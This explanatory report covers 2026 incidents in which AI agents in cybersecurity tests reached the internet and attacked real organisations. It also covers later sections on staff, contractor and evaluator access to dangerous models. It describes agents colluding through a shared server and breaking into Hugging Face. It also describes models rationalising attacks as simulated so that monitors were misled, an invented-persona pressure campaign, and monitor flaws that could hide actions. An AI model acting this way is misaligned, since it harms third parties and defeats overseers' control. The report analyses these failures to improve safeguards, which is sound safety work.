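OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents' sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal server that many sandboxes shared. That server could reach the internet, so a flaw in it could give the agents a way out.

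According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in training on 8 May, two months before the break-in, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to get through the package server, failed, and left a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the server asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until agents that should have been working separately were using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

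Around that date an OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access, but agents kept using the board. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package server. The next day a security tool flagged activity on the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop.

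On 4 July the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. Staff then found that someone had created an unauthorised account and taken administrator control. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and closed the flaws they knew about. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or realise why the agents' cooperation mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server.

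The agents were looking for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke in using flaws in the company's software and login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI connected the break-in to the agents on 20 July, after another alarm about its internal systems and 12 days after the agents had got out.

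The conditions that led to the attack on Hugging Face had existed for weeks. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events, and that may be true of the attack itself. But different groups of staff had seen the message board in May, the scanning in June and the captured server in July. Any of these could have led OpenAI to stop the tests before the agents reached another company.

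The leak probably also affected the model itself. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the attacking. OpenAI trained it while the message board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model and found that the model had probed its surroundings more often as training went on, and had sometimes earned rewards for doing so. A model trained in a leaky sandbox can therefore learn to look for leaks in later tests.

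### The connection Anthropic left open

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The test environments came from Irregular, a company that builds them for AI developers. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left machines connected to the internet without either company knowing, so Claude did not have to defeat a sandbox.

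Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same test scenario, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When the model had trouble reaching the practice target, it attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs the model recognised that the company was real, but that did not make it stop.

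The malicious package described earlier came from one run of Mythos 5. One of the 15 systems that ran it belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model failed to reach its practice target, then scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

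In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic's September paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), partly withdraws this explanation, concluding that the models explained away considerable evidence that their surroundings were real. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and varied this evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made the evidence stronger, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. When they restarted the internal model's run, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been lucky.

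While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's revised count is seven runs in four incidents, all in environments built by the same partner.

### The access AISI allowed

AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it. To compare two practice networks, it ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. In the worst, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing several people and using them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI knows of no real-world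 harm from any of the actions.

No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack its internal systems. AISI's mistake was to give agents internet access without limiting what they could do there. It had accepted this risk with weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

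The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI learned of it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team then ended every run within an hour. After the alarm, AISI stopped its test much faster than OpenAI did, but it had no monitoring designed for the test.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

AISI recorded unauthorised behaviour by agents in 8.2% of its runs (10 of 122), and Anthropic in 0.004% (6 of 141,006). The first rate is about 1,900 times the second, but the two can't be used to compare how dangerous the tests were because the organisations counted different outcomes and ran different tests. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system. All of AISI's agents had internet access and worked on one kind of challenge.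 Anthropic's total covers many kinds of tests in which a model could have got online, many of which may have given it no reason to try.

AISI's figure also depends on which models it tested. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other models in none of 44. The overall rate would probably have been lower if AISI had tested Mythos 5 less often. The runs also affected one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. A rate per run would be even less meaningful at OpenAI, where agents shared stolen credentials on the message board.

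Anthropic's figure is hard to use even for predicting Anthropic's own tests. At the original rate of 6 runs in 141,006, about four out of 100,000 similar runs would be expected to breach a real system. If every run carried the same independent risk, the chance of no breaches in all 100,000 would be about 1.4%.

But the risk was not spread evenly across the runs, as four of the six breaches came from the scenario with the unlucky name. Without that scenario, the same calculation gives between one and two breaches. If the next programme includes a scenario with a similar fault and repeats it hundreds of times, there could be far more than four breaches.

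It makes more sense to treat the three faulty scenarios, rather than the six runs, as the independent events. We should then expect about two faulty scenarios in a programme of 100,000 runs, with roughly a 12% chance of none. A clean result would therefore be much less surprising, and less reassuring, than under the first calculation. Three events are also too few to estimate a rate with any confidence. The January incident makes the estimate even less certain, because it was not among the 141,006 runs and we can't simply add it to the six.

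The incidents are more useful as evidence about what leads to breaches. In all three organisations, agents had a route to the internet, and at least some had tasks they could not complete, or believed they could not complete, in the intended way. Evaluators can address both conditions.

### A procedure for safeguards-off tests

After its incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These practices, together with the changes at OpenAI and AISI, suggest eight steps.

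| Step | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| 1. Isolate the test by default | AISI gave agents open internet access, and Anthropic's partner left it on by mistake |
| 2. Add independent network barriers | A flaw in one shared server let OpenAI's agents out |
| 3. Test the sandbox under supervision | OpenAI did not know about flaws that its agents later found |
| 4. Check that the task is solvable | Agents at all three organisations looked for other routes when the intended one seemed closed |
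| 5. Write the scope as instructions | Anthropic told models that they had no internet access, and AISI did not tell agents what was off limits |
| 6. Monitor the test live | AISI's agents acted for up to three days before anyone noticed |
| 7. Give staff the power to stop it | OpenAI's staff let a run continue after the alarm of 27 June |
| 8. Review the transcripts afterwards | Anthropic did not notice the January breach until August |

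**Isolation.** Under Anthropic's practices, a cybersecurity test should have no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model, and the keys to that service should stay outside the sandbox, where the agent can't take them. Evaluators should check this setup before every evaluation, since Anthropic and Irregular were both wrong about how theirs was set up. They can also copy the tools an agent will need into the sandbox in advance, which would remove one of AISI's reasons for allowing internet access.

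**Independent barriers.** OpenAI now puts one set of network controls around each high-risk sandbox and another around the group of computers it runs on. Suppose each barrier has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a flaw that an agent could use. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both barriers fail is 1 in 10,000. But if both barriers let traffic through to the same package server, an agent can get past both by using a flaw in that server. Roughly this happened on 9 July, when an agent blocked by OpenAI's outbound controls went around them through the package server. Real risks are harder to calculate because agents actively search for flaws and share what they find.

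**Supervised testing of the sandbox.** Anthropic wants its partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the evaluation. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should watch closely, and the sandbox should have no internet access and ideally sit inside a second sandbox.

A short trial is not enough if the evaluation will be long. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular way out in any given run. A trial of 50 runs would miss it 95% of the time, but over an evaluation of 3,000 runs the agent would have about a 95% chance of escaping at least once. Evaluators also need to repeat the trial when a stronger model becomes available, and to install routine security updates. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took over an underlying machine through a flaw that was already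 public.

**Solvable tasks.** No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators had said that some might be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. This pattern, like AISI's faulty prompt and Anthropic's unreachable targets, suggests that impossible tasks may cause misbehaviour. It does not prove it, because agents also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents given more time to reason were more likely to join the message board.

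A test's creators can show that a task is solvable by solving it themselves and keeping the solution. This is harder for the most demanding tests, which are valuable partly because nobody knows whether a model can pass them. Evaluators should give the agent a way to give up, especially on those tests. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

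The prompt should define the scope of the test by listing the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that wrongly believes it has no internet access may assume that everything it finds online is part of the exercise. An instruction not to access the internet still applies if the evaluators are wrong about the environment. Fictional targets should have names that no real organisation uses.

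Instructions help more with some models than with others. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers restarted its run with added clues that it had no authorisation. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when they ran with the prompt and software of its commercial products. Mythos 5 was much less responsive. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026), where these researchers work, now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

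**Live monitoring.** Developers' normal safeguards would stop the test, so evaluators need a monitor that allows what the exercise permits. When Anthropic ran Fable 5's classifiers on transcripts of its first three incidents, the classifiers flagged them almost immediately, probably because the opening instructions described a hacking exercise. Anthropic has since built a monitor that checks for attempts to escape or to probe the environment aggressively, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects any of these, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

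A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a different monitor, which reads transcripts after a run, on the first three incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model had not written about the harm it was causing. Evaluators would therefore benefit from using two monitors, one that reads the reasoning and one that does not.

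Agents may also be able to avoid a monitor altogether. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, found several flaws in OpenAI's system. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

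Under OpenAI's new rules, the most severe alarms go to staff who are on call day and night and can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they should pause the activity. This reverses the default that apparently applied on 27 June, when staff needed a good reason to stop the run. The new rule will interrupt some harmless tests, but half an hour of uncertainty is a reasonable limit when an agent may be attacking someone. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

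Staff also need the technical means to stop every copy of a model. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July the company found and stopped one more version. Before restarting tests, staff should know how the agents got out and remove whatever they left. In early July, OpenAI resumed testing within two days of rebuilding the package server, before its leaders understood how the agents had been communicating. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control.

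Evaluators should keep the transcripts, search them for breaches that live monitoring missed, and tell anyone affected, since the victims may not know they were attacked. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had detected the attacks.

After finding that a fast search had missed the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is decent evidence that Anthropic has not missed a similar breach, but the monitor misled by Mythos 5's excuses was also a Claude model, so Claude's review could have missed one for the same reason. People, or a model from another developer, could check a sample of the transcripts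 that Claude cleared.

### What isolation costs

Strict isolation could make a dangerous model look safe. Real attackers look things up, download tools and research their targets online. A model without internet access may fail a test it would otherwise pass, and the developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak. *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Irregular considers internet access necessary to test a model's cyber abilities fully. Irregular has an interest in defending its methods, but AISI gave much the same reason for allowing access.

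Internet access can also make a test less accurate. OpenAI's agents might have scored high on ExploitGym just by stealing the answers. For tests like this one, isolation makes the results more accurate and also protects the public.

Evaluators can recover some of the lost realism by giving agents saved copies of manuals, websites and software, or by building a simulated internet. Anthropic built one to recreate its incidents, using a task that the model could complete only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, since Mythos 5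 also used the idea of a simulation to excuse attacks on real people. A model's recognising the simulation matters less when evaluators only want to know what it can do, because a model that thinks it is in an exercise has less reason to hold back.

Some tests may still need the real internet. Anthropic will consider these case by case, depending on whether the evaluator can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its scope. In August, AISI said staff would have to justify internet access for each test rather than have it by default. AISI seems to have become stricter since then. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that it has decided to run future evaluations without internet access.

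Evaluators can find out how much capability isolation hides by running most tests in a sealed environment, then repeating a few with limited internet access while people watch. If the scores are similar, the sealed tests are probably good enough. AISI's 122 runs are few enough for a team to follow closely, but Anthropic's 141,006 are too many. If a monitor stops a run, evaluators should record it as "stopped", not as a failure by the model. Otherwise, better monitoring would make models look less capable.

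### When several developers use one evaluator

According to The Record, OpenAI and Meta, like Anthropic, said that their models had reached the public internet while Irregular was testing them in environments it had built. All three developers blamed a misconfigured environment for the attacks on outside networks that followed. This OpenAI case is separate from the Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's own environment. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* identifies Meta's model as Muse Spark. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed undesired behaviour by agents, but does not connect their cases to Irregular.

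A specialist evaluator can build better tests than most developers could alone, and can compare models from different companies. But if it makes a mistake in an environment that several developers use, they may all have the same problem at once. Each may also assume that the evaluator has checked the environment, as Anthropic apparently did. Similar breaches reported by three companies may look like three separate failures when there was largely one.

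When one developer finds a breach, an evaluator with many clients can also warn the others and check their tests for the same fault. It's unclear how well this worked at Irregular. The key findings it published from its investigation did not give the total number of incidents, according to The Record. Irregular attributed the incidents to human oversight, but this does not explain why nobody at either company noticed a problem that had affected Anthropic's tests since at least January. Developers could require an evaluator to tell all its clients about any containment failure, without naming the client whose model was involved. They could also check the network themselves before each evaluation.

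Other evaluators may have avoided the problem. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is encouraging, but an initial scan can miss an incident, as Anthropic's did.

### Reviews by outsiders

Outside reviewers have begun to check some of these accounts. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI for the pilot review that found the monitoring flaws. The review ran from 21 July to 11 August and covered the monitoring system as it had been on or before 21 July, around the time of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose anything it removed. In a separate assessment, the two organisations also examined the agents' behaviour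 in the break-in.

METR has more freedom under its arrangement with Anthropic. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The investigation was to last eight weeks at first and could be extended. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic has since given up its right to block METR's publications. Anthropic may still ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

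The study by Järviniemi and colleagues, published on 23 October, is independent of Anthropic but not of AISI, whose test went wrong. Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident the same day. Kumari reports that when Anthropic restarted the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Both organisations found Mythos 5 unusually prone to this behaviour, although Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar problems in other developers' models. The two studies explain the model's part in the incident better than AISI's part. AISI says it also intends to have METR review the incident independently.

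## Controlling access by staff and contractors

Someone with permission to use a helpful-only model can ask it for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon without stealing the weights or getting past a sandbox. An insider could also misuse a better-protected model. Transformer raises the possibility of an insider manipulating a well-behaved model into handing its own weights to a foreign government. Evaluators need the model for their work, so a programme has to decide who may use it and make sure that somebody else would notice misuse.

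The same rules should cover any model that runs without its usual classifiers, because a user who jailbreaks it faces no second barrier.

### Who gets access, and for how long

Access should depend first on need. A researcher asks to use a particular model for a particular test, and someone else checks whether a safer model would do. This keeps the number of users small, but it doesn't prevent misuse by someone who needs the model for their work. For example, the FBI blamed Bruce Ivins for the 2001 anthrax letters. Whether or not the FBI was right, he had good reason to handle anthrax spores.

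Screening covers a person's identity, work history and conflicts of interest. It is better at catching someone who takes a job to get access to a model than a trusted employee who turns hostile years later. It also depends on who does the checking, and a developer that hires through outside companies may know very little about the people who end up using its models.

Time-limited access ends on a set date unless someone renews it, so people who have moved to other projects don't keep it by default. Some limits are much shorter. Anthropic makes holders of its most powerful cloud accounts prove their identity again every hour, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. But the speed of the MegaSyn experiment suggests that a user can do a lot of harm before even a short limit expires. The user also keeps any saved answers after access ends.

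Evaluators should also have separate accounts for ordinary work and for the dangerous model. Someone who steals the ordinary login then can't reach the model, and a reviewer can read the model account's records without sorting through everyday work. Separate accounts don't help when software runs with the wrong permissions and its user doesn't notice. This seems to be a practical concern at Anthropic, which said in August 2026 that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intended.

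### Logs and the people who read them

A complete log records each request and answer, who sent the request, which version of the model replied, and which safeguards were off. Users should not be able to edit the log or switch it off. A log doesn't prevent misuse, but without one an investigator may never find out what happened.

Anthropic was neither logging nor automatically monitoring one employee's use of AI when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted many other jobs running on the computers, which is how Anthropic discovered the agents. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because no record exists. It has since added controls that it thinks would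 very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

Someone other than the user also has to read the logs, but a large company produces too many for people to read them all. Anthropic uses AI monitors to choose what people should see. One monitor reads only the model's output. It covers all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software and 5% of such output from other tool-using work. A second monitor reads both the user's request and the answer, but checks only a sample plus anything the first monitor flags. The table shows the sampling rates for mid-2026 and the chance that the second monitor would see at least one of a person's requests if it sampled each independently.

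| Internal use | Share sampled | Chance of seeing any of 10 requests | Any of 100 | Any of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Other use that involves tools | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

The sampling makes sense if the main worry is an agent that takes harmful actions. It is poorly suited to monitoring a person who only asks a model about biology, because that conversation involves no tools and would probably fall in the bottom row. Anthropic applied even the 0.02% rate inconsistently and left some non-coding use out of this monitoring, though it logged most of that use. In August it extended monitoring to most other work by agents, but this may still leave out ordinary conversations.

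The monitors look mainly for misbehaviour by the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists what they search for, including deception, sabotage of a task, attempts to avoid oversight and serious violations of what the user wanted. A helpful-only model that gives a malicious employee dangerous instructions on request is doing what the user wanted, so a programme needs a separate check on its users. Anthropic aims to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people as well as models. This is one of a set of security goals that Mowshowitz thinks the company is still some way from completing.

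Further software removes likely false alarms from the cases the monitors flag, and Anthropic's researchers read about 50 cases a week. Mowshowitz says this filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also removed most of the real problems. He is less worried if the losses are random, because repeated misbehaviour would eventually reach a reviewer. If they follow a pattern, one kind of misuse could go unseen indefinitely. Reviewers may trust a colleague too readily, and a security specialist may not recognise a dangerous biology answer. Each new reviewer is also one more person who reads hazardous material.

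### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the largest known failure of internal access control. It happened on human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to a model or compare its answers, and the developer uses their judgements in training. Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web reports that those classifiers did not block anything on the feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

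The cause was a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, which should have revealed that the blocking was off. Anthropic still had the conversations and could search them later, but no reviewer received an alert at the time.

Several of the controls described above were weak or missing. Very few of the 50,000 people can have needed unblocked answers about biology, but the setting applied to the whole platform instead of to named users. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with a model, although some feedback work only requires rating a fixed set of answers. Outside companies screened these people, and Anthropic found that many of the companies could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it plans for, who seek known weapons rather than new ones. It also acknowledged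 that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these companies, for example as a red-teamer.

This differed from giving 50,000 people a helpful-only model, because the models on the platforms may have refused many dangerous requests as a result of their training. Still, Anthropic added classifiers because it did not want to rely on refusals alone, and on these platforms it unknowingly relied only on refusals for eleven months.

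The absence of alerts could have been a clue that the classifiers were off. Some contractors were red-teamers, whose job was to try to get dangerous answers, so working classifiers should have flagged some of their requests. But nobody seems to have been assigned to check for alerts. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the classifiers were still off, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

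### What the review could establish

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the eleven months for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both legitimate and harmful uses.

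The review is fairly good evidence that contractors were not openly and repeatedly asking for help with biological weapons, because Sonnet 5 checked all the messages rather than a sample, and people read every flagged conversation that had no obvious explanation. Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it believes meaningful help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks.

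The review is much weaker evidence about the red-teamers. According to Anthropic, an attacker could have used a red-teaming job as cover, and a red-teamer's dangerous request looks like ordinary work. Staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. If one transcript came from someone with bad intentions, the sample had about an 8% chance of including it. If ten did, the chance of including at least one was about 57%, and the reader would still have had to tell a real attempt at misuse from an assigned one. A small team could have read all 378 in a few days.

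Most of the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's teams were probably legitimate tests, but an employee's name on a transcript doesn't show that the request was part of their work. To check, the company would have to compare each conversation with the project it was supposed to serve, which is possible only if someone recorded beforehand why the project needed it.

Sonnet 5 may also have missed some dangerous conversations. Having relevant experts read a sample of the transcripts it cleared would help estimate how many. A patient user could have spread a project over many short conversations, none of which looked alarming. Anthropic wants to keep data from its strongest models for 30 days because, it argues, a weapons project may be visible only across many requests. For the same reason, it may make sense to group the contractors' conversations by person before judging them.

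Mowshowitz doubts that only sustained help matters. Someone who has solved most of a problem may be stuck on a single step that one good answer might resolve. This seems right for people with some expertise, although novices probably need more help. The transcripts can't settle either argument, because they don't show what a contractor already knew or did afterwards.

Anthropic also concluded that it probably has other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about. Mowshowitz considers this the main worry, and thinks someone who claims to have defeated the classifiers may well have found a route around them rather than a clever jailbreak.

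### The contractors' key to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about a second failure on the feedback platforms, the case mentioned earlier in which contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. The contractors worked for companies that label training data, and they used the models outside their assigned tasks. The flaw gave them access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, which was running without its biological classifiers. Anthropic otherwise offered that model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

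Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its own systems had apparently not raised an alarm in the preceding weeks. The contractors did not reach customer data or core networks. Anthropic reviewed their activity logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that they are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons and would worry more about distillation.

It is unclear whether this was the incident Bloomberg reported in April. VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that a small private online group interested in unreleased AI systems gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating and had no evidence that the problem extended beyond the vendor's systems. Reuters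 reported that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity work.

The two incidents may well be the same event, but Anthropic would have to confirm it. Both happened in April and involved access to Mythos Preview through an outside company's systems. A contractor could also belong to an online group. But Bloomberg's account, as VPNCentral relays it, does not mention data-labelling contractors or a stolen key, and The Next Web does not link the contractors to Bloomberg's story.

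How serious the failure was depends on whether there was one event or two. If there was one, the people using the restricted model may have included outsiders no employer had screened. If there were two, Anthropic lost control of access to the same model twice within about a month.

### Listing every route

A programme can test its access controls by trying to list every route to an unblocked model, starting from the model itself. Staff can list the servers that run it, then everything that can send those servers a request, and then every setting that turns off a classifier or a log. Each route needs a named person who can explain why it exists and who uses it. A list of approved users is a poor starting point, because it would have missed both failures on the feedback platforms.

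At Anthropic, such a list would include the feedback platforms, any keys stored on them, evaluators with official access, and agents that can start other agents. It would also include agents allowed to work without classifiers, which an outsider might hijack through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or document the agent reads. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. It argues that people who could reliably hijack its agents would already be using them for free computing, and it has seen no large operation of that kind. This is some reassurance, but an attacker who wants one particular answer may not need a reliable method.

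Once staff have the list, they can test each route daily with a harmless message that the classifier should block. They should check that the classifier blocks it and that the alert reaches a reviewer. On the feedback platforms, this would have revealed the problem on the first day instead of after eleven months.

A daily test can't find a route that nobody has listed, but staff could detect its use by comparing the amount of text the servers produce with the amount in the logs. A large difference would mean that someone is using the model without leaving a record, as Anthropic's employee was. Every answer takes computing power, so use is easier to count than copies. The comparison would not have exposed the gap on the feedback platforms, where the conversations were on record and only the alerts were missing, so a programme needs both checks.

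Outsiders can do little to verify any of this. According to Transformer, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally, but they file these reports privately and the law sets no minimum standard for their safety practices. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can ask for an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so by August 2026. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. At the time, The Next Web knew of no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

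## Giving access to outside evaluators and defenders

Developers let some outsiders use their dangerous models. Evaluators check what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, so the public doesn't have to rely on the developer's word. Defenders, such as software makers and security firms, use a model to find and fix software flaws. An evaluator may need to study a model's internals in depth for a few weeks, while a defender mostly needs useful answers for as long as the work lasts.

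### How deep an evaluator's access goes

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy that separates access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

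With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and reads the answers and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data. White-box access covers all the internals, including activations (the numbers the network computes as it works) and gradients (which show how changing each parameter would change the result). Charnock and colleagues combine these types of access with different amounts of information to define three access levels.

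| Level | Access to the model | Information | What it can reveal | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and switched-off classifiers | Topics left out of training, the developer's standing instructions to the model, a list of safeguards | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Hazardous answers, ways past the safeguards |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and classifier scores | Detailed test methods and settings | Abilities that ordinary questions miss | Details of the model's design, more precise weaknesses in its classifiers |
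| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports, contents of the training data, rules for staff access | Hidden behaviour, including deliberate underperformance | Training methods, and possibly some of the weights |

Deeper access can save an evaluator many requests. AL2, for example, includes log-probabilities, which give the probability that the model would choose each token. If a model picks the right answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question 30% of the time, an evaluator without log-probabilities would have to ask the question 100 times to get an estimate that is usually within 9 percentage points. An evaluator with them can read the figure from a single request. But outsiders have also used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and structure that its developer meant to keep secret.

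The access levels describe how far an evaluator can see into a model, not how much harm the model could help them do. Access to a helpful-only model counts as AL1, the shallowest level, even though a malicious evaluator could immediately ask the model for help with a cyberattack. If a developer worries only about deep access, its precautions may therefore protect its trade secrets more than the public.

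The most serious risk of white-box access is that an evaluator could reconstruct parts of the model. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators run approved analyses through an interface, or by having evaluators work on site. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for developers. They found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model, but they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements.

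Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) provides some evidence that deeper access helps. Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), early versions of its classifiers, models with different amounts of protection, and documents about known weaknesses. It also let them see classifier scores, which show a tester whether a change brought an attack closer to working, not just whether the attack failed.

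The government testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests, and one attack led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards rather than only fix the specific flaw. This is Anthropic's own account, and nobody ran the same tests with less access for comparison. The explanation that access to scores and documents helped the testers is still convincing, because the same material would help a thief for the same reason.

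### Working through a request for access

Suppose a biosecurity organisation wants to test how much a closed model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and asks the developer for permission to question the model and fine-tune it on biology data. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) offers a way to think through such a request. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

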